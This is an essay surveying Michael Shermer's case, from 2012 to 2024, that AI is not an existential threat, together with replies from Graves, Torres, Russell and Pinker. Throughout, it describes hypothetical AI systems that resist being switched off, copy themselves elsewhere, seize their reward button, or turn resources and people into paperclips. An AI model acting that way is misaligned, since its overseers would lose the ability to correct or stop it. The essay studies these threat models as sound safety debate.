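# Michael Shermer's case that AI is not an existential threat, 2017 to 2026

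## Before 2017: Shermer's scepticism about predictions and the AI warnings he answered

Michael Shermer is an American historian of science and the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, a magazine that examines pseudoscience and other doubtful claims. Since 2017 he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is not an existential threat. The term usually means something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Shermer uses it more loosely in his essay *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat*, to mean a threat to the survival of "our country, civilization, or species", which includes many dangers that humanity as a whole would survive.

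The people Shermer argues against worry mainly about future AI rather than the AI of the 2010s. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can, and about the superintelligence that might follow it, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

Shermer came to AI from the study of belief, not from computing. Edge's author page, *Michael Shermer*, lists two degrees in psychology, a doctorate in the history of science from Claremont Graduate University, and books such as *Why People Believe Weird Things* and *The Believing Brain*. He also wrote a monthly column for *Scientific American*, which ran for eighteen years according to Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog. Scientific American's *Michael Shermer* page lists titles such as "Beware Bogus Theories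 of Sexual Orientation" and "How to Convince Someone When Facts Fail". He had spent decades on prophets, cranks and the people who believe them, and when futurists began predicting dates for the arrival of superhuman machines, he put them in the same category.

### "In the Year 9595"

Shermer first wrote about the subject at length in a January 2012 column. *In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) began with Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the television quiz show *Jeopardy* in February 2011. Most people Shermer asked said Watson did not know that it had won. David Ferrucci, who led the team that built the machine, said it did: "Because I told it that it won."

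Shermer argued that storing a fact is very different from feeling triumphant, and that nobody knew how to get from one to the other. He had just attended the October 2011 Singularity Summit in New York. In the version promoted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity is a moment in 2045 when machine intelligence will exceed that of all humanity a billion times over, people will become immortal, and change will be too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. Shermer distrusted the date because of what he called the Copernican principle, "that we are not special." Just as the Earth has no privileged place in the cosmos, no generation should assume that the biggest event in history will happen in its lifetime. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Shermer wrote that, for once, he would like to hear a futurist pick the year 2525 or 7510.

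This principle is a pretty good reason to discount Kurzweil's date, but a much weaker reason to discount the singularity itself. It concerns the forecaster and his hopes, and a belief can be true even if someone holds it because it flatters them. A reader, Jameson Phoenix, complained under the column that one could find a singularity plausible, and have no idea when it would come, without having taken anything from Kurzweil.

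Shermer then forecast that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence." He cited the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as evidence. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system but still cannot explain how it "thinks". A human mind is billions of times more complex, and nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness, so, he argued, nobody can program a machine to produce it.

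The last step of that argument, from "we don't understand it" to "we can't build it", is weak. Phoenix pointed out that nobody designed the human brain either, and that engineers might only need to set up conditions in which intelligence could develop. Another reader, Josh Cogliati, noted that programmers had written chess software that beat every human without first working out how humans play chess. Later work supported these readers, as engineers made their most capable systems by training them on data, with very little understanding of what went on inside. *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, which *Skeptic* itself later printed as a companion to Shermer's 2017 essay, put the objection more neatly. It argued that the brain sets only an upper bound on how hard machine intelligence is to build. The real difficulty could lie anywhere between the work already done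 and that bound, so the breakthroughs might be fifteen years off, or fifty, or more.

Past forecasts supported Shermer's scepticism, though, and some of the examples came from Cogliati, who disagreed with him. In 1963 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines smarter than people within thirty years. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. Both deadlines had passed. Shermer also reported that he had to give his talk at the summit early because a computer scientist could not get his swarm of small robots to work. Something in the room was interfering with their wireless signals. Shermer ended by predicting that, for the singularity, "we are 10 years away … and always will be."

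That joke is hard to reconcile with "centuries away". One reader, Chris Mohr, took the joke to mean that nobody knows when or whether human-level AI will arrive. That position is easier to defend but less reassuring, because it leaves open the possibility that human-level AI will arrive soon.

Watson won without feeling any pride in winning, so it did not need that feeling to do the job. A reader named Ted Fontenot asked whether a wolf feels flushed with pride when it catches a rabbit. Whether a machine has an inner life is a separate question from whether it can outperform people, but the column treats them as if answering one would settle the other.

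### The 2015 Edge question and protopia

Three years later Shermer was one of 186 respondents to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). The literary agent John Brockman, who ran the Edge website, put one question to scientists and writers each year. The preamble to this one mentioned superintelligence, "existential risks" and a recent warning from Stephen Hawking.

According to Unearned Wisdom's summary, *Michael Shermer (What to think about machines that think)*, he rejected both the hopeful and the fearful visions of AI because they rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature. He argued that people have emotions because they evolved them. Computers have no such history, so there is little reason to expect them to feel jealousy or a desire for revenge, which weakens the case for fearing a malevolent AI. He instead expected "protopia", or gradual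 improvement, and gave the example of cars. People in the 1950s imagined flying cars, but cars instead became safer and smarter year by year.

Eklof (2024), in *Protopia*, traces the word "protopia" to a blog post of 19 May 2011 by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly was tired of critics who called him a utopian, and replied that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in. A protopia is a future that gets slightly better each year and never becomes perfect. Kelly, in *Slouching towards Protopia*, adds that it holds as many new problems as new benefits, which makes it hard to picture and predict.

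Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, argues that things can improve even if each invention brings as much trouble as help. His example is the first stone hammer, which could build a shelter or break a skull. Those two uses may cancel out, but nobody could choose between them before the hammer existed, and Kelly counts the extra choice as a good in itself. That makes the total good very slightly greater than the harm, and slight gains compound. A quantity that grows by one per cent a year doubles in about seventy years and reaches 2.7 times its starting size in a hundred.

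Shermer used the idea in his book *The Moral Arc* the same year, and again in the title of his 2024 essay on AI. He also applied it to human longevity. In an undated interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he said that "one big giant discovery" that changes everything was less likely than "just small incremental things".

Protopia is hard to fault as a description of how most technology has gone. It works less well as a reason to rule out catastrophe, because yearly changes compound. A hundred yearly factors of 1.01 multiply to 2.7, but if even one factor is zero, the product is zero. A long run of small gains is evidence of what a usual year is like, but it is very little evidence about whether a ruinous year is possible. Kelly's argument doesn't exclude one either, since he says outright that technology amplifies the power to do harm as much as the power to do good.

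Protopia also depends on people learning from the harm a technology does. Kelly thinks that bans only postpone a technology, and that people learn to steer it by using it. Cars became safer this way, as engineers studied crashes and improved later models. The method works only if people survive their mistakes and have enough time to correct them. People who fear superintelligence doubt that either condition would hold.

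Other answers to Brockman's question, several of them quoted in The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), show how little followed from Shermer's premise. Kelly agreed that machines would not think like people, and concluded that they would amount to "artificial aliens", which would force humans to re-examine their roles and goals. An alien mind is not obviously safer than a jealous one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett feared "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence" rather than brilliant machines taking over, and thought that an internet crash could already destroy society within days.

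The computer scientist Danny Hillis came closest to the problem that researchers call alignment, which is how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. He compared AI with governments and corporations. People design these to serve the common good, but the designs are imperfect, and the organisations' goals drift over time from what the designers intended. This drift does not depend on emotions such as jealousy. Hillis thought that thinking machines would need human values designed into them, and that this would be hard.

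### The warnings of 2014

In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer (2017) quotes the three best known of the short warnings that set off the public argument. In 2014 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Hawking told the BBC the same year that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence".

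These statements show that some famous and technically literate people were worried, which is some evidence of danger. But they aren't arguments, and a sceptic is entitled to ask how the disaster is supposed to happen. Shermer looked for an answer in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that Musk had recommended in his tweet. He also looked at a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, had written for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

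### Yudkowsky's argument from speed

Yudkowsky began by asking why progress in AI should cover the whole distance from an amoeba to a village idiot and then stop at human genius. He argued that the human brain is simply the point evolution had reached, and that nothing about it marks the limit of what matter can do.

He then considered speed alone. It would be physically possible, he wrote, to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Cogliati's comment on the 2012 column gives a sense of why that figure is not outlandish: nerve impulses travel at about 200 metres per second and light at about 300,000,000, a ratio of one and a half million. Suppose, then, that a mind no cleverer than a person's runs a million times faster. The arithmetic is short:

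- One year is 365.25 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 31,557,600 seconds.
- Divided by a million, that is about 31.6 seconds. In half a minute of ordinary time, the fast mind gets through a year of thinking.
- A thousand such years take about 31,600 seconds, or a little under nine hours. (Yudkowsky, rounding down, says eight and a half.)

A committee that deliberates for one minute gives the machine nearly two years, and an engineer who notices something odd and sleeps on it for eight hours gives it about nine centuries. Yudkowsky wrote that "you have already lost" by the time a person has finished thinking "I should do something".

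This bears directly on protopia, because people need time to correct a technology as they use it. But "physically possible" means only that no law of nature forbids such a machine. The first AGI might not be one, and if it ran at about human speed, people would have far more time to react. Even a machine that finished planning in half a minute would have to wait for chemicals to react, parts to arrive and concrete to set. Its advantage would be greatest in work done entirely on computers, such as writing software or breaking into other machines, and smallest where it needed factories. Speed also gives the machine no reason to do harm, so the worriers need a separate argument about its goals.

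### The paperclip maximiser

In a 2003 paper and again in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI built to make paperclips. After using up its original raw material, it turns to any other atoms within reach, including those in people, and continues until it has converted the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclips and factories for making them. Shermer calls this the paradigmatic example of an AI doomsday.

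Making paperclips sounds like a silly goal, and Bostrom chose it partly for that reason, because it involves no hatred of anyone. The machine can be described as a procedure, without words like "want". It estimates how many paperclips each available plan would yield, then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Effects on people count neither for nor against a plan, so the machine could harm them without malice.

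While the machine is weak, its best plan for making paperclips might be to order more wire, which pleases its owners. As it becomes more capable, it can consider other plans, and those that secure more metal and energy score higher. A plan in which someone switches the machine off scores badly because the machine would then make no paperclips, so plans that prevent this score higher. Plans that leave humans alive score lower than plans that use the atoms in their bodies.

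In the literature, resources and staying switched on are called instrumental goals, meaning that they are sought because they help with almost any final goal. Money is similar for people, since a missionary and a gambler have little in common but both can use more of it. A machine built to make postage stamps, calculate digits of pi or even cure a disease would have the same instrumental goals as one built to make paperclips, so picking a nicer-sounding goal does not by itself make the machine safe.

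This is also why Shermer's 2015 answer misses the argument, at least as summarised. He was surely right that computers have not inherited jealousy or a taste for revenge, but the absence of those emotions does not change the ranking of plans. Computers have not inherited pity or shame either, which help stop people from treating one another as raw material.

The thought experiment rests on assumptions that a sceptic can attack. One is that the goal is open-ended, with no point at which the machine has made enough. Bostrom thinks that asking for exactly a million paperclips would not solve this. He argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine that can never be quite certain of its count can always improve the odds by checking again, which also uses resources. It would be harder to construct a disaster scenario around a machine that settled for "probably about a million". Another assumption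 is that builders capable of making a superintelligence would give it only one crude objective. The most important is that the machine gets from ordering wire to resisting its owners without anyone noticing in time to stop it. Shermer challenged this last assumption when he returned to the subject in 2017.

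## The 2017 column and essay: the arguments and the replies

Shermer's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) went online in February, and Scientific American printed it in March as "Apocalypse AI". He made the case at greater length in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat*, which ran in his own magazine.

These headlines make different claims. Someone who thinks AI is not a threat *yet* can still want researchers to start working on safety today, but that work has no purpose if AI is not a threat at all. Editors often write headlines, so "yet" may not have been Shermer's word, but he was the publisher of *Skeptic* and presumably agreed to the unqualified "not" in its headline.

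Most of what Shermer wrote supports only the milder headline. A long chain of conditions, slow progress and the poor record of past predictions of doom can make a disaster look unlikely or distant, but they can't rule it out. The unqualified claim that AI is not an existential threat depends on his two weakest arguments, that doom scenarios project human drives onto machines and that a machine without feelings cannot want anything. If sound, these two arguments would apply at any date.

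Shermer deserves credit for printing an opponent's essay beside his own, in a special section called "AI Danger". Matthew Graves, a staff writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*. Émile Torres was less polite, calling Shermer's argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2017.

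### Winfield's five ifs

Shermer first argued that every doomsday scenario depends on many conditions and fails if any one of them does. He took his example from Winfield (2014), *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, a *Guardian* article by a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol. Winfield lists five conditions: people must build an AI equivalent to a human, it must come to understand fully how it works, it must improve itself into a superintelligence, it must start to consume resources (by accident or from malice), and people must fail to switch it off. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible.

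Neither man put numbers on the chain, so the ones here are only illustrative. If the five steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of all five is about 3 per cent. At 0.9 per step, it is about 59 per cent. So the number of ifs alone doesn't determine whether the outcome is improbable or more likely than not.

The steps also aren't independent. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*, and so on. The blogger jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people who break an event into stages tend to skip this and estimate the late stages as if the world would still be as it is today. The standard example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages.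 Silver gave Trump at best even odds at each of the last two, even supposing that he had passed the first four. But if Trump had passed those four, Silver would have badly underrated him.

The same is true of Winfield's ifs. An AI as capable as its builders could learn whatever they know about it. People could easily pull the plug on a 2017 computer, but the last if is about pulling the plug on a superintelligence. The table shows how this changes the combined probability when the chance of building human-level AI stays at one half.

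| Step | Guess made in isolation | Guess given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| People build human-equivalent AI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It understands how it works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It improves itself into a superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| It starts to consume resources | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People fail to pull the plug | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **All five** | **about 3%** | **about 11%** |

Some of the steps are also optional. An AI could improve itself without fully understanding itself, just as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without knowing any genetics. And the AI doesn't have to improve itself, because human engineers could build the superintelligence through ordinary research.

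Graves made this his main reply to Shermer. He accepted that a chain fails if any link fails, and added, in Shermer's favour, that vivid detail makes a story feel more likely while making it less probable. But he said his own claims were about outcomes that could come about in many ways. AGI might come from better algorithms, faster hardware or copying the brain, and ruling out one of these leaves the others possible.

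That works well for the first three ifs but much less well for the last two. Whichever way superintelligence arrives, its goals must still conflict with ours and people must still fail to correct it. Adding the probabilities of many possible routes can also inflate an estimate if the guess for each is slightly too high, just as multiplying the probabilities of many steps can shrink one. Shermer's demand that worriers defend every necessary step is therefore fair, but he was wrong to treat the number of steps as if it already showed that the probability was low.

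The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, set out a similar chain of conditions for a human villain who wants to use robots for mass murder. The villain would need technical brilliance and a team of perfectly loyal conspirators, and the plot would have to survive blunders, stings and bad luck. But how hard these conditions are to meet depends on the technology. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe how AI could spread expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens to small groups or lone individuals. Someone with that help would need less brilliance and fewer conspirators.

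But suppose Winfield's chain did come to a 3 per cent chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent in expected deaths to the certain loss of about 240 million people, without counting those who would have lived later. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 3 per cent chance of crashing. A reader called Simon commented under the column on Shermer's own site that an improbable event with such consequences is worth some money to prevent. Another reader, Bill Pennock, replied that warnings of catastrophe were unhelpful because the risk was very low and the precautions cheap. But if the precautions are cheap and they work, that is a good reason to take them. Large stakes don't justify worrying about every danger, since someone can always invent a one-in-a-trillion apocalypse. A 3 per cent risk is far greater than that, though both could be called improbable.

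### Time to notice, and an off switch

Shermer next argued that AI had developed much more slowly than forecasters expected, which gave people time to build in checks at each stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Schmidt thought people would then turn the computers off. Shermer also mentioned the "big red button", an off switch that Google's AI company DeepMind was developing. He quoted Andrew Ng of the Chinese technology company Baidu, who said that fearing an AI takeover was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars".

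Swoboda and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, and separate the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They see little hope in the later ones, because a superintelligence could anticipate being switched off and copy itself elsewhere first, or become so entangled in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. They also note that Schmidt himself had come to see AI as an existential risk by 2023, though he worried about malicious users rather than a superintelligence.

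The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to the off-switch argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from his 2019 book. He argued that staying switched on is an instrumental goal for almost any machine. He compared telling people to "just switch it off" to telling them to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting the stones in the right places. This is right about a machine that greatly outclasses its operators, but it doesn't apply to a clumsy early system that tries to resist and gets caught. Schmidt's question is a good one for that kind of system. A series of such failures would give people a warning and something to study.

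Shermer's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the checkpoints before superintelligence. But for those checkpoints to work, people must recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and every developer must agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Developers can't reliably predict what new abilities a model will have, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

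Slow progress in the past is also only a modest guide to speed in the future. Russell recalled in *Scientific American* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The anecdote shows that a breakthrough can surprise the experts, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Graves had a better kind of evidence, a 2013 survey in which the median estimate from leading AI researchers was a 50% chance that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050. Thirty-three years is a long time, but nobody knew how hard the safety work was, so nobody could say whether that was enough time.

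Torres had a more specific reason to expect the pace to change. Cars cannot build better cars, but AI systems might build better AI systems, which would build better ones in turn, a process called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first such system takes a year to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. The following designs take six months, three months and so on, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2, any number of generations fits inside two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every generation takes a year, and progress is as steady as Shermer expected. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows.

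So recursion makes an explosion possible but not inevitable, and Torres admitted that no one knew how probable it was. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, later gave reasons to expect the slower cases. He argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which proceeds at its own pace, and that a machine would need people to help build faster processors. This is a serious objection to an overnight takeover, but a weaker one to a takeover that lasts several years, during which people keep supplying the processors because the machine is useful.

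Shermer's column ends by saying that there is "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems". Graves could have agreed with much of that sentence, but he thought the work should start early because safety is hard to add afterwards. He gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose an easy way of handling text and left later programmers with many security holes to patch. Russell made a similar reply to Pinker, who trusted engineers' safety culture. He said that this culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Humans are only likely to notice a problem in time if some of them are looking for it, and in 2017 many of the people looking were those Shermer called dystopians.

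### Alpha males and ants

Shermer's argument about human drives came from Pinker, who wrote that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker traced such drives to evolution, as Shermer did in his own 2015 answer. Pinker complained that people who predict these dystopias never considered that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wishing to annihilate anyone.

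Shermer went further in his Scientific American column, writing that Pinker suggests the gentler outcome is "equally possible". Pinker's answer gives no such odds, and they would be terrifying if correct, because the other outcome would be just as likely.

Pinker's central premise is sound. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom starts from nearly the same premise, his orthogonality thesis, which Russell quotes: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Pinker concludes that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate us, while Bostrom concludes that it need not care about us. Both conclusions follow, but Bostrom's is the one that matters for the paperclip maximiser.

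Torres illustrated the difference with ants. Builders who bulldoze a colony to make room for a suburb don't hate ants, but they have other plans for the land and far more power. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would have to be evil to be dangerous. It is weaker as a forecast, because the ants did not design the builders, choose their goals or test them first. The analogy depends on two disputed assumptions, that the machine is already overwhelmingly powerful and that it has the wrong goals.

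Torres also argued that goals which are nearly right might be no better than wrong ones, just as dialling nine correct digits out of ten doesn't reach someone who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted. The analogy illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it. Some small errors do little harm, as when a letter with a slightly misspelt address still arrives. Nobody in this exchange showed whether errors in an AI's goals would be like that or like a wrong digit.

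Shermer's *Skeptic* essay distinguishes an amoral AI that destroys people inadvertently from a malevolent one that enslaves or exterminates them, and it says the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario is indifferent rather than evil. But as Torres noticed, Shermer's rebuttal is about the malevolent kind. A reader named John, who himself rejected Bostrom's argument, told Shermer in a comment under the column, "you haven't addressed it. You've avoided it."

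Pinker did address it in his later essay, where he called the paperclip story self-refuting. He said it requires people clever enough to build an omnipotent AI but stupid enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too dim to understand what its makers meant. The point about testing is a good one and would have strengthened Shermer's case. The point about understanding is much weaker because, as Pinker himself had explained, a machine can know what people meant and still have a different goal.

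### Whether wanting needs feelings

Shermer then argued that a computer that "wants" to make paperclips must have emotions. In the essay, he supported this by quoting the science writer Michael Chorost, who said that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all".

Torres called this perhaps the worst error in the essay. A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city street without feeling anything. Chorost could reply that the bulldozer will not fight back when someone removes the shoe. Torres's other example, which comes from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, is not open to that objection. A heat-seeking missile also feels nothing, but it changes course when its target does, and in that sense it pursues the target and overcomes the target's efforts to escape.

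"Want" here can mean having a desire that feels like something, or steering towards a result and correcting for obstacles. Only the second is necessary for the danger. Pinker, whom Shermer had just cited as an authority, described motivation in the same 2015 answer as "a kind of feedback and control", a description that also fits a missile. Shermer's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. He objected to other people projecting human psychology onto machines, but then assumed that a machine could pursue a goal only as a human does, by feeling something about it.

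In the other half of the argument Shermer used in the column, Chorost wrote that as soon as an AI wants anything, it lives in a world of rewards and punishments, including "punishments from us for behaving badly". This is in effect a proposal for controlling AI, and engineers do train many systems with reward signals. Graves explained where it might fail. If a trainer rewards a machine by pressing a button, then, as with the paperclip maximiser, pleasing people is the machine's best plan only while it is weak. Once it can seize the button, doing so is a better plan, because its earlier training did not teach it that the trainer's satisfaction was the goal. Punishment also works only while the punisher is stronger, so Chorost's argument offers some comfort about early systems and very little about a superintelligence.

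### The record of failed prophecies

Shermer's last argument was that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". His essay opens with a list of thirteen things people have called existential threats, including nuclear war, overpopulation, asteroid strikes, nanotechnology and Vladimir Putin.

Any surviving record of extinction predictions will show only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. If a thousand worlds each face a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, and another thousand face a 0.1 per cent risk, about 590 of the dangerous worlds and 995 of the safer ones will still have people after five centuries. Historians in all the surviving worlds will find that past extinction predictions all failed. Their survival does make it more likely that they live in one of the safer worlds, but in this example it shifts the odds by a factor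 of less than two, and the record of failed predictions adds no further evidence.

The problem doesn't arise for smaller disasters, which leave witnesses. Shermer's loose definition of an existential threat includes the end of a country or a civilisation, and on that definition the record can count as evidence. But then the figure of zero is doubtful, because countries and civilisations have ended, and some of their citizens presumably foresaw it. Thirteen is also a small sample. If each warning on Shermer's list had an independent 10 per cent chance of coming true, there would still be about a one in four chance that all thirteen failed. Several of the warnings, including those about nuclear war and global warming, are still unresolved.

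A warning also differs from a prediction because people may act on it. Pinker compared the fear of AI to the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to disrupt older computers at the start of 2000. Programmers had spent years fixing their code beforehand, so the lack of trouble that New Year is poor evidence that nothing needed fixing. Most of those worried about AI were likewise warning of what could happen if nobody acted. Torres objected to Shermer's division of the field into utopians and dystopians because Kurzweil, the leading utopian, had voiced serious concern about superintelligence, while Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky all thought that a superintelligence with the right goals could make the world far better.

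The track record is still a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that clever people are frightened, because clever people have often feared things that came to nothing. But it can't refute the arguments that Bostrom and others had made by 2017.

Shermer does not seem to have answered Torres or Graves in print. In *Protopia*, his later essay for Skeptic, he repeated almost word for word his 2017 description of an amoral AI that becomes too intelligent to stop. But he now told readers to "Forget the Hollywood version" with its malevolent robots, which is roughly what Torres had asked him to do.

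## 2020 to 2024: the case restated after ChatGPT

On 14 February 2020 Shermer recorded an episode of his podcast with Stuart Russell. Russell thinks the danger comes from engineers nearly always building AI to pursue a fixed objective as well as it can. Skeptic's page for the episode, *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, lists topics including the alignment problem and Russell's answers to Kelly and Pinker. The page still has "coming soon" where the transcript should be, so there is no written record of how Shermer responded.

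That June, Russell debated Pinker, the sceptic Shermer relies on most, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). Pinker complained that the scare stories all involve a machine with a single goal, when even a car has brakes and a muffler. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and designers will always leave something off the list. His example was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it as something they value, because nobody has had the option of changing it, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

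A machine may give nothing to something its objective leaves out. Suppose it has 100 units of energy to divide among farms, hospitals and heating, and its objective includes only farms and hospitals. Every unit that goes to heating lowers its score, so heating gets nothing, however carefully the designers balanced the other two. If they add heating to the objective, the machine takes from whatever the objective still omits.

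Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about exactly what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose it gives a plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the owner knows which case it is and can stop a bad plan, waiting for the owner is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. A machine that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting. The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and Russell admitted that the machine might also change what people want so that they are easier to please.

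Russell told Pinker, though, that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, since there would probably be early warnings and people would probably act on them. He objected to the idea that engineers could solve the problem without discussing it.

Shermer used almost none of this when he next wrote about AI at length. He quoted Russell only for a comparison between AI and nuclear energy, and called him a Cambridge computer scientist, though Skeptic's own page for the podcast correctly lists him at Berkeley.

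### Seven reasons

Two documents from March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, prompted Shermer to restate his case. One was an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 33,000 signatures, including those of Russell and Christof Koch, the neuroscientist Shermer had cited in 2012 to show how far off thinking machines were. The other was a *Time* article by Yudkowsky, who thought the letter did not go far enough, as Pocketmags' *Is AI a Threat?* notes. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

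Shermer was discussing both by 8 April, when he released an episode with the science fiction writer David Brin. The notes to Skeptic's *AI SciFi* quote some of the passages he later used in print. He answered in full in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which Skeptic put online on 26 July 2024. The essay also appeared in Skeptic's Volume 29 Number 1, an issue with six articles on AI. It gives seven reasons to doubt that AI is an existential threat, most of them familiar from 2017.

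| Reason given in 2024 | Relation to 2017 |
|---|---|
| Machines did not evolve emotions, so the analogy with human minds is false | Carried over |
| Doom scenarios project "alpha-male" drives (Pinker) | Carried over |
| A machine without feelings cannot want anything (Chorost) | Carried over |
| A machine with moral emotions could reason its way to morality | New |
| People will see trouble coming in time to act | Carried over, with a reply to Bostrom |
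| Doom scenarios refute themselves (Pinker) | New |
| History has never produced a utopia or a dystopia, and change leaves time for checks | Reworked; Winfield's five ifs now support it |

Shermer's seven reasons overlap, so they provide less independent support than their number suggests. The first three are all versions of the claim that machines lack human drives, and two others are versions of the claim that people will have time to react. Shermer no longer quotes Eric Schmidt or Andrew Ng, and he drops the weak claim that doomsday predictions have a "zero percent" success rate.

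The essay has oddly little to do with ChatGPT. Shermer mentions the "media hype" around its release, but he doesn't discuss what it or GPT-4 could do, and his example of a machine without feelings is still Watson. This omission matters for his first reason, which is that AIs will have no need of emotions and nobody, except perhaps terrorists, would have a reason to program them in. Nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line. The model learns largely by predicting human writing, which is full of people who scheme, lie and beg for their lives, and it needn't feel anything to reproduce what they do. So even if Shermer is right that evolution gave machines no drives, they could still pick up the corresponding behaviour from that writing.

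### The escalator of reason

For his first new reason, Shermer asks why an AI that developed moral emotions wouldn't also develop reciprocity, cooperation and altruism. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's image of reasoning as an escalator. People who start to reason about how others should treat them soon find that the same reasoning applies to how they should treat others, and it can carry them further than they meant to go. Chorost applied this to machines, which he said would have to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate and would meet resistance if they behaved badly.

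This is better read as a dilemma than as a contradiction of Shermer's preceding argument that AIs won't have emotions. Either a machine has no feelings, in which case it wants nothing and is harmless, or it has them, in which case reason will lead it to morality. But the dilemma leaves out a machine that pursues a goal without feeling anything, which is the kind Bostrom and Russell worry about.

Pinker explains the escalator more carefully than Shermer does. In the Future of Life Institute debate he agreed with David Hume that reason cannot supply goals, and said that the ability to reason "doesn't by itself give you moral goals". He argued that my interests must also depend on how you treat me, and I must need to persuade you. I then can't get far by insisting that only my interests count, because you can say the same about yours, so we are pushed towards something like the Golden Rule.

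The argument persuades me only if I need you. Chorost's version has the same condition, because its machine operates in an economy run by humans. An early AI that depends on people for electricity and chips might well find cooperation worthwhile, but an AI that no longer depended on them could follow every step of Singer's reasoning and be unmoved, just as a chess player can understand why an opponent wants to keep a rook and still take it.

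Humans are the only creatures known to have widened their moral concern through reasoning, as Singer describes, and their example is not very reassuring. Shermer himself quotes the filmmaker James Barrat's remark that people don't consult field mice before ploughing up their dens. Some people have reasoned their way to caring about mice, which supports Singer's argument, but people still plough up the dens.

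### Are the doom scenarios self-refuting?

Shermer's other new reason comes from Pinker, who argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that doom scenarios are self-refuting because they assume brilliant designers who never test their AI and a brilliant AI that misunderstands them. The point about misunderstanding fails because a machine can understand a wish without sharing it. Pinker tried to defend that point in 2020 by saying that avoiding such blunders is part of intelligence. Russell replied that if "intelligent" means behaving as we would wish, there is no problem by definition, but we still have to work out how to build such a machine.

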